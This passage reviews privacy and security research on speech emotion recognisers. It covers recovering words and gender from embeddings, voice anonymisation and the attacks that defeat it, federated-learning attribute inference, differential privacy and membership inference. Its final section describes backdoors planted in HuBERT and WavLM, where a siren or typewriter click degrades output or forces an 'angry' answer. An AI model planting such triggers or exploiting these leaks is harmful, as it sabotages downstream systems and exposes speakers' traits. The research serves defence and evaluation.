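Embeddings can also reveal what a person said. One of Cai and colleagues' anonymisation methods replaces each frame of WavLM's output with the average of the four most similar frames from another speaker's recordings, and a separate network turns these averages alone into sound. A speech recogniser got 3.0 percent of the words wrong in this rebuilt speech, compared with 1.8 percent in the original audiobooks. A company that stores WavLM's frames should therefore assume that someone could recover almost every word.

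The experiment does not show that someone can reconstruct a conversation from one averaged embedding per clip. Such an embedding does not preserve the order of the sounds. The experiment also deliberately changes the speaker's voice, but this hides the speaker's identity poorly. After an attacker's verification system was trained on speech converted in the same way, it matched clips of the same original speaker with an equal error rate (EER) of 15.2 percent. The method keeps the length of each speech sound, and people differ in their rhythm and timing.

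### Training the embedding to hide gender

The defence that Jaiswal and Mower Provost tested works much like SISER, the system that makes speakers harder to distinguish. Their network has one part that computes an embedding, a second that predicts whether arousal or valence is low, medium or high, and a third that predicts the speaker's gender. The gender classifier tries to be as accurate as possible, while the part that computes the embedding learns to minimise:

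Loss = emotion loss − λ × gender loss

Because of the minus sign, training favors embeddings from which the gender classifier makes mistakes, and λ sets how strongly. Jaiswal and Mower Provost kept only networks whose gender classifier did no better than chance on validation clips. They then simulated an attacker who has other recordings of people whose gender is known, computes embeddings of those recordings with the same network and trains a new gender classifier on them. The table gives average recall in percent for the networks that predict arousal from audio. Guessing would score 33 for arousal and 50 for gender.

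| Dataset | Arousal, ordinary training | Arousal, with defence | Attacker's gender recall, ordinary training | Attacker's gender recall, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Improv | 63 | 60 | 65 | 56 |
| MSP-Podcast | 70 | 69 | 68 | 56 |
| IEMOCAP | 67 | 69 | 70 | 57 |
| MuSE | 63 | 60 | 67 | 55 |

The defence removes more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing and lowers arousal recall by at most 3 points. But some information about gender remains, even though the classifier used in training could no longer detect it. A stronger penalty can make the defence less effective, as on MuSE, where raising λ from 0.75 to 1 increased the attacker's recall from 55 to 59 percent. Word choice also gives some indication of gender, since networks that used only transcripts leaked it too, with recall of 61 to 62 percent before the defence and 52 to 53 percent after it.

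These networks learned from spectrograms and had fairly little gender information to remove. Linear classifiers can identify gender almost perfectly from WavLM's embeddings, so the same defence may work less well there or reduce emotion accuracy more. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) uses a similar method on wav2vec 2.0, but to stop a depression detector from relying on the speaker's identity.

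### Separating the words from the voice

Aloufi and colleagues include emotion among the attributes to hide. They first tested what an attacker could infer from embeddings produced by the original wav2vec, the predecessor of wav2vec 2.0. A simple classifier recognised emotion with 56 percent accuracy on IEMOCAP and 74 percent on RAVDESS, and gender with 83 and 99 percent accuracy, respectively. They split the clips 80/20 into training and test sets and do not mention keeping speakers separate, so having the same speakers in both sets may have made both tasks easier.

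Their defence learns a disentangled representation, which has separate parts for different kinds of information. One branch of the network replaces its output with the nearest of 512 learned codes, too few to hold much beyond the speech sounds. A second branch represents the speaker's identity. On the "high" privacy setting, the system passes on only the words, which it can speak in an artificial voice. The "moderate" setting also keeps the speaker's identity, for example so that a voice assistant can recognise its owner. The "low" setting sends the original recording.

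Across four kinds of attacker and four datasets, accuracy in inferring gender fell from 76–99 percent on the original audio to 51–69 percent on "moderate" and 42–54 percent on "high". The leak on "moderate" is hard to avoid because a representation that identifies a person will usually also indicate their gender. Results well below 50 percent on "high" suggest that the test sets were small or unbalanced, or that the attackers had not retrained on filtered speech, as a determined attacker would.

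The filter reportedly makes speech only slightly less intelligible, with word error rates of 0.6 to 1.2 percent on "high". These rates are surprisingly low for rebuilt speech, because Cai and colleagues' newer systems got 2.2 to 4.7 percent of the words wrong on clean audiobooks. The filter is also slow, taking about 40 seconds to run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that Aloufi and colleagues used to stand in for a home device. It also prevents emotion recognition from the voice, so it suits people who don't want their mood analysed but is no use to a service that offers such analysis.

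### Hiding the speaker but keeping the emotion

The VoicePrivacy 2024 challenge asked teams to build an anonymiser that changes a speaker's voice but leaves the words and the emotion intact. The organisers give the example of call centres, which might want to send calls to an outside firm for analysis without revealing who the callers are. They measured privacy by the equal error rate (EER) of an attacker trying to match speakers, and usefulness by word errors and the unweighted average recall (UAR) of a wav2vec 2.0 emotion recogniser.

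The attacker in this test is strong, with several recordings of each target and a copy of the anonymiser, which they use to process those recordings and to retrain their verification system on anonymised speech. The EER is 4.6 percent on the original recordings. Of the 36 anonymisers submitted, 28 raised it to at least 10 percent, 15 to at least 30 percent and six to at least 40 percent.

Cai and colleagues tested several methods of hiding the speaker under the challenge's rules to measure how they affect emotion. Some of these methods transcribe the speech and have a synthesiser read the transcript aloud in a voice and style copied from another clip. The table gives percentages averaged over the development and test sets. Guessing one of the four emotions would give a UAR of 25%.

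| Version of the speech | Speaker verification (EER) | Emotion (UAR) | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | 70.1 | 1.8 |
| Frames swapped for another speaker's | 15.2 | 49.2 | 3.0 |
| Resynthesised, style copied from a voice-converted clip | 34.7 | 43.0 | 4.2 |
| Resynthesised, style copied from a random clip | 47.9 | 33.6 | 4.7 |
| Resynthesised, style matched with an outside emotion recogniser | 43.6 | 36.9 | 4.4 |
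| Resynthesised, style matched with the challenge's own recognisers | 45.2 | 52.4 | 4.2 |

In the first four rows, emotion recall falls each time privacy improves. When the synthesiser copies a random clip, the attacker can do little better than guess, but emotion recall falls by more than half. Recall is still 8.6 points above guessing, probably mostly because the synthesiser still reads out the words.

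The system in the last row seems to avoid the trade-off when it uses the recognisers that also score the test, which a real anonymiser could not do. For each clip, it uses them to find another speaker who expresses the same emotion, then copies that speaker's style. With Wagner's podcast-trained recogniser instead, recall is only 3.3 points higher than with a random clip.

The teams' results follow the same pattern, though less closely. In *NTU-NPU System for Voice Privacy 2024 Challenge* (2024), emotion recall falls from 49.1 percent for a system with an EER of 10.5 percent to 38.5 percent for one with an EER of 43.2 percent. Recall had already dropped to 37.7 percent for a system with an EER of 22.9 percent. The best overall result in the challenge was an EER of 40.4 percent with an emotion recall of 60.8 percent. However, Tomashenko and colleagues report that this system broke the rules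 on how to anonymise the attacker's training data, which may have weakened the attack and made the system look more private than it is.

The test measures privacy on audiobooks and emotion on IEMOCAP, so it does not show how well the systems hide the identity of a speaker who is shouting or crying. It also calculates the EER separately for men and women, so an anonymiser is not penalised for leaving every speaker's gender obvious.

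At least three teams tried to preserve emotion by feeding embeddings from Wagner's recogniser into their synthesisers. If speakers can be identified from those embeddings as accurately as from the ones Cai and colleagues tested, this method restores some of the identifying information that the rest of the system removes.

In the call-centre example, the company wants the anonymiser to preserve emotion, but the caller may not. Tomashenko and colleagues argue that keeping emotion is generally compatible with European data protection law if nobody can link it back to the individual or use it to reveal sensitive health information. A call centre can easily make that link, because its own records show who called and when. Anonymisation protects the caller's identity from the outside firm, but it does not stop the company from attaching the returned emotion scores to the caller's account.

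### What average error rates hide

An attacker who misidentifies most speakers can still be a serious threat if they can tell which of their matches are correct. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how many speakers an attacker can match while almost never making a false match. They used one of the challenge's baseline anonymisers and gave the attacker up to 200 anonymised clips of each target.

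With 30 clips of the target, an attacker can average their embeddings and compare the result with a new clip, or compare the new clip with all 30 and use the closest match. When the threshold lets through only one in 10,000 pairs of clips from different people, averaging finds 0.2 percent of the true matches and the closest-match method finds 18.8 percent, rising to 52.8 percent with 200 clips. The equal error rates with 30 clips are high and nearly the same, at 36.3 percent for averaging and 35.1 percent for the closest match.

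An attacker comparing a target with 10,000 strangers would thus expect about one false match, and would have a better than even chance of finding the target's own clip. These figures are rough because each test has about 50,000 pairs from different people, so only five false matches determine the threshold. The gap between the methods is still far too large to dismiss, and it means a high EER does not guarantee privacy for everyone.

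Tsaprazlis and colleagues also found that accent and gender survive anonymisation. Simple classifiers trained on embeddings of anonymised speech recovered both with near-perfect accuracy, though the paper gives no exact figures. Measuring the similarity between two embeddings did no better than guessing, so testing only this weaker attack would again have made the anonymisation seem safer than it was.

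The gender result may partly reflect the choice of replacement voices. The researchers chose voices with "desired speaker attributes", and if these matched the original speakers, the classifier could have detected the gender of the replacement voice. The accent leak is less surprising, because accent affects which speech sounds a person produces, and anonymisers try to preserve those sounds to keep the words intelligible. The study tested only one anonymiser, so others may hide these traits better.

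### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act restricts emotion recognition according to where people use it. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, including voice characteristics used for this purpose. A classifier that uses only a transcript appears to fall outside this definition, even though language models can recognise much of the emotion in podcasts from the words alone.

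Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a call centre may not score its agents' moods to judge their performance, but the ban does not cover the customers on the same calls.

Outside workplaces and schools, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 50 also requires organisations that use such a system to inform the people exposed to it, except in some lawful uses in criminal investigations. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for all these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer apply to them.

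## What leaks when emotion recognisers are trained on people's speech?

A company can avoid collecting recordings by training its emotion recogniser on users' own devices, a method called federated learning. But the updates the devices send back can reveal a speaker's gender, age or accent. Adding noise to the updates reduces this leak but also makes the recogniser less accurate. A finished model may also reveal whose speech it was trained on, though the evidence for this is weak. A flaw in a widely shared pretrained model can affect every recogniser built on it.

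### How federated learning works

A central server sends the current model to a selection of phones or other devices, known as clients. Each client trains the model on its own recordings and returns the changed weights. The server then averages the results into a new model for the next round. In the common version, called FedAvg, the new model is:

θ ← Σ (nₖ / N) θₖ

Here θₖ is the weights from client k, nₖ is the number of clips that client has, and N is the total number of clips across all clients in the round. In another version, FedSGD, each client processes one batch of clips and sends only the gradient, which measures how the error on those clips changes with each weight.

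In federated learning, the recordings stay on the device, but the model updates it sends are computed from them. In a classifier's first layer, the gradient for each weight is an error signal multiplied by one of the input numbers. If the device trains on a single clip, the changes to that layer are scaled copies of the clip's embedding, which can contain information about the speaker's identity and gender. Training on a batch mixes several embeddings, so less detail about each clip survives, but all the clips come from the same person.

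In *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning*, Li, Zhang and Liu (2023) reconstructed one-second voice commands from a small network's gradients, with one clip per update. When the network's input was a spectrogram, a speaker verification system matched 90.5 percent of the reconstructions to the original speaker. When the input was a more heavily processed summary of the spectrum, it matched only 2.5 percent. The leak depended heavily on the input, and they did not test embeddings from pretrained models.

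### Inferring gender from emotion recognisers' updates

In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) tried to infer gender from the updates of an emotion recogniser. They used embeddings from five self-supervised models (APC, VQ-APC, NPC, TERA and DeCoAR 2.0) and the hand-crafted Emo-Base features. They did not test wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. The recogniser was a small network that distinguished four emotions in IEMOCAP, CREMA-D or MSP-Improv.

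In Feng and colleagues' study, the attacker knows the network's design and training settings and sees individual clients' updates, but has none of the clients' recordings. To learn how gender affects an update, the attacker trains similar recognisers on public recordings of people whose gender is known. Feng and colleagues used two of their three datasets as the public recordings and attacked clients from the third. The attacker identified a client's gender correctly 70 to 97 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

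The highest figures come from two datasets with very few speakers, ten in IEMOCAP and twelve in MSP-Improv. The researchers divided each person's clips among ten simulated clients. On CREMA-D, which has 91 speakers, the attacker was right 70 to 87 percent of the time. However, the researchers also normalised each speaker's features separately, which hides some differences between voices, so a system without this step might leak more.

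Nearly all the information came from the first layer. The table shows how often the attacker was right, in percent, using updates from only one layer. The ranges cover all datasets and inputs.

| Layer | FedSGD | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| First | 73–97 | 70–94 |
| Second | 60–81 | 52–61 |
| Output | 55–65 | 50–59 |

This is what the mathematics would suggest, because only the first layer's gradient contains the embedding directly.

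Pretrained embeddings did not always leak more than hand-crafted features. With FedAvg, the attacker's average success over the three datasets was 84 percent for the hand-crafted Emo-Base features and between 77 and 90 percent for the pretrained models. The lowest figure was for VQ-APC, a version of APC that uses learned codes. The attacker's success was about 9 points lower with VQ-APC than with APC, and the two models recognised emotion equally well, so coarser embeddings may protect privacy without making emotion recognition worse.

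### Age, accent and mood

*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) tested more traits and newer models. Each client fine-tuned a speech recogniser on a single clip, and the attacker used only simple statistics of the resulting weights, such as their average and spread. The table shows the attacker's accuracy, in percent, at choosing between two options.

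| Trait | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 64 | 63 | 46 |
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Native or non-native accent | 100 | 80 | 93 |
| Speech disorder (dysarthria) or none | 59 | 76 | 81 |
| Calm or angry | 52 | 67 | 83 |
| Happy or sad | 50 | 54 | 75 |
| Calm or fearful | 46 | 48 | 73 |

A transcription service built on Whisper could therefore reveal something about its users' moods, even though it was never meant to recognise emotion. But each emotion test has only 48 clips, all acted.

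Al-Ali and colleagues argue that a trait leaks most when it is rare in the model's earlier training data, because unfamiliar speech causes larger weight changes. To test this, they first trained the wav2vec 2.0 recogniser on 137 clips from speakers with ten accents. The attacker's accuracy in telling these accents apart fell from at least 90 percent to at most 20 percent, while five other accents remained easy to identify.

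This explanation fits age less well, since the volunteers who record audiobooks presumably include both age groups. The low figures for gender are not reassuring either, because the attack is very simple. The 2021 attack inferred gender much more accurately, although from a different kind of recogniser.

In these studies the server follows the normal procedure and only analyses what it receives. A malicious server could alter the model to extract more from each update. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that clients can detect this by checking the model's weights before training, and that such attacks are therefore not a serious threat in practice. The check would not stop a server that leaves the model unchanged.

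### Hiding the updates in noise

Clients can add random noise to their updates before sending them. Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022) tested this in *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, using APC embeddings and Emo-Base features on the same three datasets. Each client shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size, which limits the influence of any one clip, and then adds noise to the weights.

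Differential privacy is a limit on how much a result can depend on any one piece of data. A noisy procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one clip, and any set of results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Changing one clip can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so the result reveals almost nothing about the clip. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

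The table averages the results over the three datasets and two kinds of input. The attacker sees one update per client, and guessing would give 50 percent recall for gender.

| ε | Loss of emotion recall (points) | Range of losses | Attacker's gender recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 85.7 |
| 50 | 0.8 | −0.2 to 2.2 | 61.2 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 0.4 to 3.1 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.8 to 3.4 | 50.8 |
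| 5 | 5.4 | 3.0 to 8.8 | 49.7 |

Protection weakens when the attacker sees several updates from the same client. Each client takes part in about 20 of the 200 training rounds and adds new noise each time. Averaging 20 updates reduces the noise to less than a quarter, while the client's gender stays the same and becomes easier to detect. With ε at 50, an attacker who saw all of a client's updates identified gender with 82.3 percent recall. Recall also rose sharply at 25, but not much at 10 or 5. The most obvious attacker is a server that receives every update, so a company would need an ε of about 10 and lose about 2 points of emotion recall.

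The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. At an ε of 10, e^ε is about 22,000. Feng and colleagues also set δ to 0.5, a condition that a procedure could satisfy even if it published a client's data half the time. With a δ of 0.00001, the same amount of noise would correspond to an ε of about 41 under their formula. They call the method "user-level", but their definition protects a single clip, and gender affects all of a person's clips.

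The only evidence for the defence is that one attack failed. That attacker had learned from updates without noise, and one trained on noisy updates might do better. Feng and colleagues (2021) also suggest protecting clients by combining several of their updates before the server sees them.

### Was this person in the training data?

Membership inference means determining whether a given recording or person was in a model's training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-supervised Speech Models* (Tseng, Kao and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a model pretrained on recordings from an online clinic. Anyone who found a celebrity's voice in the training data would know that the celebrity had been a patient.

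The attacker can only feed recordings to the model and examine the embeddings. The attack scores a recording by how much its frames differ from one another, and a person by how similar their clips are. In a stronger version, a small network learns to compute these scores. The researchers compared clips from LibriSpeech's training set, which the models had learned from, with unseen clips from its development and test sets.

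The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random clip or person from the training data scores higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. For recordings, the stronger attack had an AUC of 0.94 against HuBERT, 0.92 against wav2vec 2.0 and TERA, and 0.83 against CPC. For speakers, its AUC was above 0.999 against all four models.

These scores may mostly reflect differences between the two sets of clips. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used a simple classifier to separate LibriSpeech's training and test clips without any speech model. Its AUC was 0.998 with acoustic features and 1.000 with metadata such as clip length and file size. An attack that responded only to clip length could therefore look like successful membership inference. They did not test HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0,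 so this explanation is likely but unproven.

Tseng and colleagues played the recordings backwards before giving them to HuBERT, and the attack's AUC for recordings hardly changed (0.932 against 0.936). They concluded that reversing audio is a poor defence, but HuBERT had not been pretrained on the reversed clips. The attack therefore probably detects something that reversal leaves intact, such as length or background noise, rather than whether a clip was used in pretraining. The team also tried non-members from VCTK, a separate dataset, but its recordings may differ from LibriSpeech's in even more ways. A fairer test would leave randomly chosen speakers from one collection out of pretraining.

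Better-controlled tests have found little leakage. Dong and colleagues attacked Audio Flamingo 3 and a related music model, whose training data is public. The attacks had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.52, about what guessing would give, on two datasets whose training and test clips a simple classifier could not tell apart.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioTrace*, fine-tuned three speech LLMs on some of 1,285 recordings from YouTube videos that were newer than the models, then tried to identify which recordings they had used. Existing attacks did little better than guessing. Their method, which measures the model's confidence when it answers questions about a recording, reached an AUC of 0.60. Fine-tuning more heavily on the recordings raised the AUC further.

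None of these three studies tested an emotion recogniser. Emotion datasets are small and researchers usually train on them repeatedly, so emotion recognisers may memorise more of their training data. Even if people learn that a model was trained on their speech, deleting the recording does not remove its influence on the weights. As a possible remedy, *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) explores making a HuBERT-based speech recogniser forget a particular speaker.

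### Flaws inherited from shared models

Most recent emotion recognisers start from one of a few public checkpoints, files containing a pretrained model's weights. Anyone can download a checkpoint, alter it and publish the new version. *BadEncoder* (2021) showed that hidden triggers, or backdoors, planted in pretrained image models can affect the classifiers built on them. It left other kinds of data to future work.

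Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) have since demonstrated the same problem for speech in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*. They altered HuBERT and WavLM so that an everyday background sound, such as a siren, makes the models' embeddings nearly useless. They did not need the original training data or any knowledge of what later developers would build. The table gives results for HuBERT base in percent.

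| Task | Original model | Original, with siren | Altered model | Altered, with siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (accuracy) | 62.0 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 34.7 |
| Speaker identification (accuracy) | 81.9 | 79.1 | 76.9 | 0.7 |
| Transcription (word errors) | 11.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 | 98.4 |

The altered model loses only 0.7 points of emotion accuracy on ordinary clips, so a developer who tested it on them would have no reason to suspect anything. Yun and colleagues also played the siren through a loudspeaker in a real room, but they tested only transcription there, and the system got more than 80 percent of the words wrong.

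That attack makes an emotion recogniser unreliable but does not let the attacker choose its answer. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) tried to make a small speech LLM answer "angry" whenever a clip contained a typewriter click. The researchers took a WavLM encoder from a tampered system, froze it, and trained the rest of a new system on clean data. The new system still answered "angry" for 63.5 percent of the non-angry clips that contained the click. When the tampered part was the language model or the layers connecting it to the encoder, the figure was 17 to 19 percent, and some of those answers may have been ordinary mistakes.

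The same approach failed for transcription, age and gender. Fortier and colleagues suggest that emotion is more vulnerable because its labels are ambiguous. Clean training data clearly contradicts a false transcript, but "angry" is a plausible label for many clips. They used CREMA-D both to plant the trigger and to train the new system, so the trigger might not survive training on a different dataset.

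Yun and colleagues tested defences only on transcription. Removing 60 percent of the model's neurons cut the word error rate with the siren to 37.3 percent, but doubled the rate on ordinary speech to 23.4 percent. Fine-tuning the whole model for a long time brought the rate with the siren below 20 percent, but needed at least 80 hours of labelled speech. MSP-Podcast is the only one of the six common emotion datasets that is that large. A simpler precaution is to download checkpoints from their original developers and check that the files match, but this doesn't help if the original is flawed.

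Even an untampered checkpoint can make attacks easier, because an attacker can study its weights to find small changes to a recording that distort the embeddings. *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (2021) examines such misleading inputs for systems built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Emotion recognisers that use the same frozen model share its weights, so one altered recording could plausibly mislead several of them. This is an inference from how the systems work, whereas Yun and colleagues directly measured how hidden triggers affect emotion recognition. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so fine-tuned recognisers may share fewer weaknesses.
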